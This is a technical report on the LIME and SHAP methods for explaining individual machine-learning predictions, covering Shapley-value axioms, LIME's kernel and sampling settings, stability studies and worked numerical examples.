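# SHAP and LIME: the axioms behind Shapley-value attributions, how SHAP approximates them, and their limits on images

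## Explaining one prediction by scoring its features

LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, called its attribution, for its share in the model's output. A feature can be a column of a table, a word, a pixel or a region of an image. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) appeared in 2016. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) appeared in 2017 and bases its attributions on the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the participants. Both methods can compute attributions by switching off different sets of features, running the model on each altered input, and fitting a linear function to the outputs, but they often produce different results.

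*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. Without any information about the passenger, a model predicts a 32 percent chance of survival. The prediction rises to 67 percent when the model is given that she was an adult woman travelling third class. In the explanation, her sex accounts for the rise, while travelling third class lowers the prediction and being an adult lowers it slightly.

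These explanations are local because they cover one input, not the model's behaviour in general. They are also post hoc, meaning they are produced after training and don't change the model. A short decision tree doesn't need a post hoc explanation because a reader can follow its rules. But Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out that the most accurate models for large data sets are often too complex even for experts to interpret. To explain one prediction, they use a simpler model in place of the complex one.

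### What a user can do with an explanation

In the standard example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, argues that a doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge and decide whether to rely on the prediction.

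In a more telling example, they trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism. It reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of a single prediction was enough to show that it should not be relied on. The explanation gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out posts shared these quirks, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the fault.

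People affected by a decision also have reasons to want it explained. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick consider an applicant whom a lender has refused. An explanation might reveal a wrong entry in the applicant's file or identify the factor the applicant needs to improve. An oversight agency could use similar reports to look for discrimination.

Attributions can show that a classifier relies on a word in the header of a post, but they are less suited to advising the refused applicant, because the size of a feature's share does not show how far its value would have to move to change the decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore treat attribution as one narrow kind of explanation, alongside rules, examples and counterfactuals (descriptions of what would have had to be different). They also warn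 against reading attributions as causal effects outside the model.

### Masks, coalitions and marginal contributions

Let f be the model and x the input whose prediction we want to explain. The output f(x) is one number, such as a price, a risk score or the probability of a class. If the model scores several classes, the user picks one and explains its score.

Methods in this family divide an input x into M features. A mask z is a list of M ones and zeros, where one means "keep this feature" and zero means "remove it". Most models cannot run on an input with missing features, so every method needs a mapping, hₓ, that turns a mask into a complete input. The mapping keeps a feature's original value where the mask has a one and substitutes another value, called the fill-in, where it has a zero. The fill-in might be a word count of zero for a text or a grey patch for an image. The subscript shows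 that the mapping is specific to x, and the mask of all ones always gives back x.

The set of features that a mask keeps is called a coalition, the game theory term for a group of players who act together. The value function v assigns a number to each coalition S. In the simplest case, this number is the model's output on the masked input, v(S) = f(hₓ(z)), where z is the mask that keeps S. Some versions instead average the output over many fill-ins. The full coalition has the value f(x), the output to be explained. The value of the empty coalition, v(∅), is the output with every feature removed. It is called the base value, and in the Titanic example it was 32 percent.

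M features form 2^M coalitions: 4 for two features, 1,024 for ten, more than a million for twenty.

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is the change in output when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

In a linear model, adding a feature changes the output by the same amount whichever coalition it joins. Suppose the model multiplies a feature by 3 and adds the product to the terms for the other features. If the feature's value is 7 and its fill-in is 5, adding the feature always raises the output by 3 × (7 − 5) = 6, so 6 is the natural attribution.

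For other models, removing one feature at a time from the complete input can mislead. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two inputs is 1. If only one input is hidden, the answer is still certain to be 1. Removing one at a time therefore makes both inputs look irrelevant, although the answer depends only on them. The expected output changes only when both are hidden, falling to 3/4 if each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Revealing either input first then raises it by 1/4, and revealing the other adds nothing.

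This kind of redundancy is common in real data. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and measured how often the classification changed when they replaced one feature with a random value. For more than half of the 19,537 people, replacing any single feature never changed the classification. Removing one feature at a time would have given every feature a score of zero for those people, which is why there is interest in coalitions of every size.

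### A sickness score with two symptoms

The rest of this report uses a small example from Lundberg and Lee. A model computes a patient's sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough. Either symptom alone gives a score of 5, both together give 2, and neither gives 0. The patient in this example has both.

| Coalition | Mask (fever, cough) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | (0, 0) | 0 |
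| Fever alone | (1, 0) | 5 |
| Cough alone | (0, 1) | 5 |
| Fever and cough | (1, 1) | 2 |

The example is medically odd, since a second symptom makes the patient less sick, but it is a useful test case because the two features interact so strongly that their marginal contributions change sign. Either symptom contributes 5 when added to the empty coalition, but subtracts 3 when the other is already present.

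The base value is 0, so the whole score of 2 must be divided between the two symptoms. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, how to split it. Crediting each symptom with the score it produces alone gives 5 + 5 = 10, which is too much. Crediting each with the change it makes when added to the other gives −3 − 3 = −6, which has the wrong sign.

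### The additive form and how to fit it

LIME and SHAP both express their answer as a linear function of the mask:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Lundberg and Lee call g the explanation model; we call it an additive explanation here. The constant φ₀ represents the output with all features removed, and the coefficient φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. A one in position i of the mask adds φᵢ to the total, and a zero leaves it out. With all features present, g equals φ₀ plus the sum of the attributions, and we can check that total against f(x).

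An additive explanation is easy to read because it gives each feature one positive or negative number. But g has only M + 1 coefficients to describe 2^M outputs. It gives fever the same number whether or not the patient also coughs, while in the model the effect of fever on the sickness score depends on the cough. Any additive function that matches the first three rows of the table must give 10 in the last row, where the model gives 2, so no additive explanation reproduces all four scores. The choice of coefficients determines how the error is distributed across the rows.

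Weighted least squares is the usual way to make that choice. Give each mask z a weight w(z) that says how much an error there should count. Then choose the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible:

Σ w(z) [v(z) − g(z)]²

where v(z) is the value of the coalition that z keeps. The simplest instance is fitting a single constant to two numbers, say 0 and 6. With equal weights the best constant is their mean, 3. If errors at the 6 count double, the best constant moves to 4, the weighted mean. With more coefficients the principle is the same, and a computer finds the answer by solving a set of linear equations.

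The choice of weights can reverse the signs of the coefficients. If the mask that keeps both symptoms gets zero weight in the sickness example, three scores remain for three coefficients, and the fit is exact, with φ₀ = 0, 5 for fever and 5 for cough. If the empty mask gets zero weight instead, the fit is again exact on the other three masks, but now φ₀ = 8, with −3 for fever and −3 for cough. Both symptoms have gone from raising the score to lowering it, although the model, its four outputs and the form of the explanation are unchanged. Neither LIME nor SHAP uses these extreme weightings, but the two methods do weight masks differently.

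### From dividing gains to explaining models

In 1953, Shapley set out to determine how much taking part in a cooperative game is worth to each player. He later described this value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" (Shapley, 1967, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*). The same idea applies to predictions if the features are treated as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

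Statisticians took the first step in that direction, but to explain a whole regression rather than a single prediction. In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) used the Shapley value to compare the importance of correlated predictors, dividing among them the share of variation that the regression explains. According to Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, they had reinvented a method that Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed in 1980, which averages each predictor's contribution over all the orders in which predictors can enter the regression.

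Much of the argument for SHAP was published before SHAP was named. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to individual predictions in 2010. Their method works for any classifier, and it estimates the values by sampling because the number of coalitions grows too fast to evaluate them all. In 2016, Datta and colleagues proposed a broader framework for measuring the influence of inputs, and they chose the Shapley value because it is the only measure that satisfies a certain set of properties.

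LIME, from the same year, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input. Ribeiro and colleagues did not derive it from game theory. They fitted the simple model by weighted regression, giving more weight to masked inputs that resemble the original. LIME also allows other simple models, such as decision trees, but it takes the additive form when it fits a linear model to features that are either present or absent, as *midr* (2025) notes.

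Lundberg and Lee first connected the two lines of work in a workshop paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). They called their attributions "expectation Shapley values" and showed that a regression like LIME's can produce them if it uses the right weights. They also compared these attributions with LIME's on a decision tree with ten features, and found that changing the weights reversed the direction of some estimated effects. The reversal in the sickness score therefore doesn't come only from extreme weights.

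The 2017 conference paper introduced the name SHAP and expressed six earlier methods in the additive form. Three of them were already based on Shapley's formula: a regression method that Lundberg and Lee trace to Lipovetsky and Conklin, the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and the framework of Datta and colleagues. The paper's main novelty was including the other three, LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two work only on neural networks and pass credit for the output backwards through the layers to the input. The accompanying Python library, shap, has since become the best-known implementation.

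Placing six methods in one class makes them comparable but does not rank them. Any constant and any list of M numbers, even a random one, define a function of the additive form. For the sickness score, coefficients of 5 and 5 fit the form as well as −3 and −3 do, so the form alone does not determine which coefficients to use. According to Sarpong and Commey, such methods differ in how they compute the coefficients.

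## How LIME fits a local linear model

A complicated model may be almost linear close to one input, even if no linear function describes it overall, and LIME relies on this. Ribeiro and colleagues required an explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input x, a property they called local fidelity, and accepted that the explanation might be wrong elsewhere. They also wanted explanations short enough for a person to understand, and a method that works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs.

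### The objective and the procedure

One formula combines these aims:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

LIME searches a family G of simple models, such as linear functions or decision trees, for the model g that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). The loss L measures how poorly g approximates the model f near the input x. The kernel πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity.

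If g is linear, the loss is the weighted sum of squared errors from the previous section, with the weights

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the original input and the altered one, and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 at the original input, 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at a distance of 2σ. A small width therefore restricts the fit to near-copies of the original input, while a very large one gives all altered inputs almost the same weight.

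The penalty in the 2016 paper is zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly takes too much computation, so Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation they call K-LASSO. It selects K features with the Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

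The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the input into features that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image (connected patches of similar pixels). The model itself may work on something less readable, such as word embeddings.
2. Draw N random masks. For each one, choose how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choose that many features at random.
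3. Turn each mask into a complete input and record the model's output. In an image, the removed superpixels become grey.
4. Weight each mask with the kernel.
5. Fit the linear function.
6. Show the user the features with the largest coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why Inception, a Google image classifier, had labelled an acoustic guitar as electric. With K set to 10, the explanation highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Each explanation of Inception took about 10 minutes in 2016. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured 4.4 seconds for a later version of the network on a recent graphics processor.

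The choice of features limits what LIME can find. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no set of superpixels explains the label, because the tone is everywhere. The linear approximation can also fail if the model is highly nonlinear even close to x. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the fit on the sampled masks and reporting it to the user.

### The original tests

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by applying it to models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to at most ten words for any prediction. On average, LIME recovered more than 90 percent of the words that the model had used. A simpler method, which removes one word at a time, did much worse on decision trees because removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.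 The test shows that LIME finds the right features in small models, but it doesn't check the sizes of the coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether explanations help people, starting with the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". They trained a second version after deleting many of the words that would not generalise. The original was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0 percent against 88.6) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about atheism and Christianity (57.3 percent against 69.0). Mechanical Turk workers who saw explanations of both classifiers side by side were good at picking the one that generalised better. They also did well with explanations from the one-word-at-a-time method, though LIME's were more useful. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

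In a follow-up, workers with no training in machine learning marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each round. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and raised its accuracy on the web pages.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them.

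| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group took a second look without explanations, so part of the change may come from having more time to think, though this is unlikely to account for all of it. But the flaw was crude, and an explanation can reveal that a model relies on snow in the background without accurately describing the model near one photograph.

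### The image software differs from the paper

Most people who use LIME on images run the software with its default settings, which differ from the original LIME paper in almost every step. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes these settings in full.

| Choice | 2016 paper | Default image software |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift |
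| Masks | Every number of kept features equally likely | Each superpixel kept with probability 1/2 |
| Fill-in | Grey | Mean colour of the superpixel |
| Distance | Euclidean (L2) | Cosine |
| Kernel width | No fixed value | 0.25 |
| Linear fit | K-LASSO | Ridge regression with penalty 1 |
| Number of masks | 5,000 to 15,000 in the reported runs on text and tree models | 1,000 |

Ridge regression adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the error. This shrinks the coefficients towards zero but rarely makes one exactly zero, so almost every superpixel has a nonzero coefficient. Users usually look at the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

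The cosine distance between the full mask and one that keeps k of M superpixels is 1 − √(k/M). The software also puts a factor of 2 in the kernel, so the weight of such a mask is

exp(−(1 − √(k/M))² / (2 × 0.25²))

A mask that keeps 90 percent of the superpixels has a weight of 0.98. The weight falls to 0.50 if 50 percent remain, and to 0.02 if 10 percent remain.

### What the coefficients converge to

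Garreau and Mardaoui then worked out what the default procedure computes when the number of masks is very large. They left out the ridge penalty, which matters little when there are 1,000 masks and about 100 superpixels. They proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values:

βⱼ = a₁ E(πf) + a₂ E(π zⱼ f) + a₃ Σ E(π zₖ f), summed over all k ≠ j

E is the average over random masks, π is the weight of a mask, f is the model's output on the masked image, and zⱼ is 1 if the mask keeps superpixel j. The constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend only on the number of superpixels and the kernel width.

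The formula is linear in f. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. The formula also becomes much simpler for a very wide kernel, where all masks have the same weight:

βⱼ = 2 [E(f | zⱼ = 1) − E(f)]

Since each superpixel is present in half of the masks, the coefficient for superpixel j equals the average output with it present minus the average output with it absent. In the sickness example, the average score is 3.5 when the mask keeps fever and 2.5 when it doesn't, so fever gets a coefficient of 1.

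Garreau and Mardaoui checked the limit on simple models where the right answer is obvious. If the model is linear in the pixels, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the original value and the fill-in value. This formula is exact for any kernel width, and it agrees with the attribution of 3 × (7 − 5) = 6 in the previous section.

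They also studied a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise, with black as the fill-in. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape is spread over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1), so four superpixels get 1/8 each. A second superpixel halves the first one's coefficient even if it contains only a sliver of the shape.

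Real networks are not linear, but the exact result for linear models suggests that LIME's score for a superpixel may still be close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients, an attribution method from 2017, averages the model's gradient along a straight path between the fill-in image and the original, then multiplies it by the change in each pixel. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME's top five superpixels with the five that had the highest sums. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists. Two lists of five that share three items have an index of 3/7, or 0.43.

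| Images | Network | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 1 layer | 0.99 |
| | 4 layers | 0.81 |
| | 8 layers | 0.75 |
| | 12 layers | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-type photographs | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 |
| | DenseNet121 | 0.42 |
| | InceptionV3 | 0.35 |

Chance would give about 0.05 for photographs with 60 superpixels. LIME's rankings on the smallest networks are therefore close to those of a linear approximation, but the agreement weakens as the networks grow. The coefficients differed considerably even where the lists overlapped. The comparison is not useful for a random forest, because its output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

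### How the kernel width changes the answer

With few features, the kernel width can determine the sign of an attribution. The sickness score shows this when LIME draws its four masks equally often and has no ridge penalty. A very wide kernel gives each symptom a coefficient of 1. At the default width of 0.25, the mask that keeps both symptoms has a weight of 1, each mask that keeps one has 0.50, and the empty mask has 0.0003. Each coefficient is then −2.99, almost the same as if the fit ignored the empty mask. The sign changes at a width of about 0.76.

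Both answers describe the model correctly. Near this patient, who has both symptoms, each symptom lowers the score by 3, but averaged over all the masks, adding a symptom raises it by 1. The kernel width determines which of these effects the explanation shows, and LIME has no rule for choosing the width.

The default width has much less effect on an image with 100 superpixels. If each superpixel stays with probability 1/2, nearly all masks keep between 35 and 65 of them. The default weights range only from 0.26 to 0.74 across these masks, and applying them raises the average number kept from 50 to about 51. The fit is therefore close to the wide-kernel formula and describes how the model behaves when half of the image is missing. A narrower kernel can't fix this on its own, because the software hardly ever draws a mask near the original image. The chance that a mask keeps at least 90 of the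 100 superpixels is less than one in 10¹⁶. The 2016 paper's sampling avoids this problem because it draws every number of kept features equally often.

In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) show how LIME can fail on a photograph that a network classifies as a hyena with 99.5 percent probability. When they divided the photograph into 50 superpixels, the network's outputs on the masked images varied enough for LIME to pick out a region. With 200 superpixels, the outputs on half-masked images were nearly all alike, and so were LIME's coefficients.

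Their remedy is to draw a new probability q between 0 and 1 for each mask and keep each superpixel with probability q. This makes every number of kept superpixels equally likely, as in the 2016 paper. To correct for the change, they multiply the weight of a mask that keeps i of k superpixels by

(k + 1) × C(k, i) / 2ᵏ

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i superpixels out of k. They tested the method on 150 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, with ten runs of 1,000 masks per setting. The sampled outputs covered a wider range than with ordinary LIME, the coefficients differed more from one another, and the linear function fitted better on average.

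But the correction reweights the masks to match the original sampling distribution. For 50 superpixels, it multiplies the weight of a mask that keeps 45 of them by about one ten-millionth. With unlimited masks, the stratified version would give the same coefficients as ordinary LIME, so it does not make the explanation more local. Stronger contrast between coefficients is weak evidence of accuracy, because noise can produce it too.

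### Why repeated runs differ

Two runs of LIME on the same image can give different explanations because each run draws its own masks. If the model were linear in the mask and the fit had no penalty, any sufficiently varied set of masks would give the same coefficients. When features interact, no linear fit can match the model's output on every mask, so the coefficients depend on which masks the run drew. Drawing a mask twice has the same effect as doubling its weight.

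*Green LIME* (2025) identifies this instability as the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed in the LIME package makes a result repeatable, but a different seed could still give a different explanation. Drawing more masks reduces the variation. Garreau and Mardaoui proved a bound on how many masks are enough for the coefficients to converge, but it is too large to use in practice. It grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and contains the factor exp(4/width²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width.

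In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured the instability on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten random seeds for each. Even with more than 2,000 masks, the lists of the top 20 superpixels from different runs had an average Jaccard index of only about 0.4. Tan et al. traced this to extremely small weights. In their setup, removing a single superpixel reduced a mask's weight to about one ten-millionth. The linear model's fitting errors then have almost no influence compared with the ridge penalty, which pulls all the coefficients towards zero.

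This diagnosis does not apply to the default settings, because Tan and colleagues combined the Euclidean distance from the 2016 paper with the width of 0.25 that the software uses for cosine distance. The squared Euclidean distance between a mask and the full mask is the number of superpixels removed, which can reach 100 or more, while the cosine distance here never exceeds 1. Under the default settings, a mask that keeps half of the superpixels still has a weight of 0.50. In *ULIME*, a thesis on LIME for images, Ansari also found that an unnormalised distance led to poor explanations, while the default distance and equal weights for all masks gave good explanations of similar quality.

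GLIME instead draws masks in proportion to their weight and then counts them all equally, which leads to the same limit as LIME. It does this by keeping each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from only 200 to 400 masks. With 1,024 masks, the overlap of the top 20 superpixels was 0.998 at a width of 0.25, 0.77 at a width of 0.5 and 0.66 at a width of 5.

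The high agreement between runs at the narrowest width is weak evidence that they capture anything about the model. The formula gives each superpixel a 0.9999999 probability of staying at that width, so almost every sampled image is the unaltered original, and runs that use the same images will agree regardless.

Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 5, with ten participants in each part of the study. When the model's prediction was correct, participants rated how well the explanation matched their own intuition, and GLIME scored 3.37 against 2.96 for LIME. When the prediction was wrong, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME scored 3.42 against 2.33 for LIME. These ratings measure how convincing people found the explanations, which can differ from how faithful the explanations are to the model.

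Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) group LIME's weaknesses under locality, fidelity, stability and efficiency in *Which LIME Should I Trust?*, and note that improving one can worsen another. *Green LIME* chooses samples using the statistical design of experiments instead of at random. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2025) propose a more stable variant for medical images in *MindfulLIME*.

LIME's default settings ranked superpixels fairly consistently in a 2026 test. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared how the runs ranked the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), LIME scored 0.889. Two variants that fill the removed regions with generated imagery scored 0.852 and 0.723. The test covers only the strongest superpixels, whose ranks are probably the easiest to reproduce.

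Agreement can be much lower on other images. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a classifier of scanned documents, with Euclidean distance, a width of 1 and no penalty. The average rank correlation between runs of LIME was 0.43 with quickshift superpixels and 0.98 with a plain grid of 16 squares. Agreement rose with the number of masks and fell with the number of regions, so dividing the image more finely requires running the model on more masked images to get a repeatable explanation.

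## The Shapley value and the properties that single it out

The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions over every order in which the features can be added. Unlike LIME's attributions for fever and cough, it doesn't depend on a kernel width. It is the only way of dividing the output among the features that satisfies a few conditions.

### An average over orders

Begin with the base value and add the features one at a time, crediting each with the change in output when it joins. Do this for each of the M! possible orders and take the average:

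φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)], summed over all orders

where Pᵢ is the set of features that come before i in a given order.

The two symptoms in the sickness score can be added in only two orders. In each, the symptom added first gets 5 and the other gets −3. Each symptom's Shapley value is (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two values add up to the patient's score of 2. LIME with a wide kernel also gave each symptom 1, but the two methods generally disagree when there are three or more features.

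The average also gives credit to both inputs of the expression "1 OR 1". Each adds 1/4 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 1/8.

Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, works through a larger example with invented numbers. An analyst estimates the probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19 from three facts: no dry cough, a fever and a positive nasal swab. The estimate is 0.10 with no facts and 0.98 with all three. With one fact it is 0.05 (no cough), 0.20 (fever) or 0.96 (swab). With two it is 0.15 (no cough and fever), 0.93 (no cough and swab) or 0.99 (fever and swab). The six orders give these contributions:

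| Order | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cough, fever, swab | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| No cough, swab, fever | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Fever, no cough, swab | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Fever, swab, no cough | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Swab, no cough, fever | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Swab, fever, no cough | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.033 | 0.072 | 0.842 |

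In every order, the contributions add up to 0.88, the difference between 0.98 and 0.10, because each step starts where the previous one ended. The averages therefore also add up to 0.88, apart from rounding.

Many orders repeat the same marginal contribution. Fever adds 0.10 to the empty coalition in both of the orders that start with fever. Grouping the orders by the coalition S that feature i joins gives the more common form of the formula:

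φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i

The factorials count orders, since the members of S can be arranged before i in |S|! ways and the other M − |S| − 1 features can be arranged after it in (M − |S| − 1)! ways. Dividing the product by M! gives the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For fever, the weights are 2/6 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other fact and 2/6 for the coalition of both. Its Shapley value is therefore (2 × 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.03 + 2 × 0.05)/6 = 0.072, as in the table.

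A very small or very large coalition has much more weight than a medium-sized one. Feature i is equally likely to take any position in the ordering, so the coalitions of each size share a total weight of 1/M. With ten features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while each of the 126 coalitions of four other features has a weight of 1/1,260.

### Shapley's conditions

Shapley did not begin with the formula. In 1953 he listed conditions for a player's expected payoff and proved that only one rule meets them. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives three conditions. One of them does two jobs: if the players outside a group never change the value of any coalition, the members of the group must share exactly what the group earns. Covert and Lee (2022), in their lecture *Shapley values*, split this condition in two and so list four:

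- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- **Symmetry:** if two features make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same attribution.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Additivity is the case of a plain sum.

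Efficiency lets a reader account for the whole difference between the base value and the output. Without it, a risk score could be 20 points above the base value while the attributions added up to only 12, and the applicant could not tell where the other 8 came from. Symmetry keeps the features' names and their positions in a table from affecting the result. The null-player condition gives zero attribution to a feature that the model does not use. Linearity is useful for models built from parts. For example, a random forest's output is the average of its trees' outputs, so its attributions are the average of the trees' attributions.

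Linearity is the hardest of these properties to defend to someone who wants to understand a single prediction, because that person usually has one model and isn't interested in sums of models.

### Young's alternative to linearity

Young (1982; journal version 1985), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaced linearity and the null-player condition with one condition, strong monotonicity. It requires that if a game changes so that a player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that player's share does not fall. The Shapley value meets this condition because it is an average of marginal contributions with positive weights. Young proved that it is the only efficient and symmetric rule that does.

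If the sickness model is revised to add one point whenever the patient has a fever, the scores become 6 for fever alone, 5 for cough alone and 3 for both. Fever's marginal contributions rise from 5 and −3 to 6 and −2, while cough's stay at 5 and −3. The Shapley values are now 2 for fever and 1 for cough, so fever gets the whole extra point. A rule that always splits the output equally would give each symptom 1.5, so cough would get half of the extra point even though its marginal contributions did not change.

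Strong monotonicity excludes the equal split. Cough's marginal contributions did not change, so its share must not change either. More generally, a feature's attribution can depend only on its own marginal contributions. Young pointed out that the uniqueness proof needs only this condition, which is weaker than strong monotonicity.

Lundberg and Lee carried these ideas over to explanations under new names.

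| Game theory | Explanations | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Local accuracy | The base value plus all attributions equals the output |
| Strong monotonicity | Consistency | If no marginal contribution of a feature falls when the model changes, its attribution does not fall |
| Symmetry | Symmetry (absent from the 2017 theorem) | Features with the same marginal contributions get the same attribution |
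| None | Missingness | A feature already absent from the original input gets zero |

Consistency matters when comparing models. If a bank retrains its model so that debt raises the risk score more in every coalition, a lower attribution for debt would mislead an auditor. But consistency only concerns how one feature's attribution changes between two models, and is not enough on its own to compare two features within the same model.

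Missingness resembles the null-player condition, but it applies to features that are absent from the input, such as a failed measurement, rather than to features that are present and have no effect. If the full mask stands for an input with all its features present, missingness rules nothing out, so Fisher omits it. The null-player condition doesn't have to be assumed separately because it follows from Young's three conditions.

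### Why only one rule remains

Young's proof breaks a game into simple pieces. For any non-empty set of features R, the unanimity game u(R) has the value 1 if a coalition contains every member of R, and 0 otherwise. After subtracting the base value, any value function is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by a number. For the sickness score:

v = 5 u(fever) + 5 u(cough) − 8 u(fever, cough)

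Each symptom alone is worth 5, and the last term corrects the total for both from 10 to 2.

Airiau shows in *The Shapley Value* that every game has exactly one such sum. There are 2^M − 1 unanimity games, as many as there are non-empty coalitions that need a value, so it is enough to show that no combination of them with a non-zero multiplier is zero on every coalition. Suppose one were, and let R be a smallest set with a non-zero multiplier. On R, all the other terms are 0, so the combination equals R's multiplier, which contradicts the assumption because that multiplier is not zero.

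Any rule that satisfies local accuracy, symmetry and consistency must give the Shapley values. The proof is by induction on the number of terms. Two features are interchangeable if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither.

1. **No terms.** The output never changes, so all features are interchangeable. By symmetry they get equal attributions, and by local accuracy these add up to 0. Every feature gets 0.
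2. **One term, c × u(R).** A feature outside R makes the same marginal contributions as in the game with no terms, namely zero, so by consistency it gets 0. The members of R are interchangeable and share c equally.
3. **More terms, for a feature that is missing from at least one of them.** Delete every term that does not include the feature. These terms have the same value with it and without it, so its marginal contributions stay the same. By consistency, its attribution does too. The remaining game has fewer terms, so the attribution is already known to be the Shapley value.
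4. **More terms, for the features that belong to all of them.** Every term is 0 until all these features are present, so they are interchangeable. By local accuracy, they share whatever part of the output the other features did not receive. By symmetry, they share it equally.

To find fever's attribution in the sickness example, we delete the term for cough alone. This leaves 5 u(fever) − 8 u(fever, cough), a game in which both symptoms together have the value −3. To find cough's attribution in that game, we delete the term for fever alone. Only −8 u(fever, cough) remains, and by symmetry each symptom gets −4. Cough therefore also gets −4 in the game with two terms, and fever gets the rest, −3 − (−4) = 1. Consistency lets us carry the result from one game to the next, but we need symmetry to divide the −8 between the two symptoms.

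Young's 1982 version arranges the terms differently because it covers only games in which two separate coalitions never lose value by merging. The sickness score is not such a game, since 2 is less than 5 + 5. Pintér (2008) shows in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* that the theorem also holds for all games, using a proof that avoids unanimity games.

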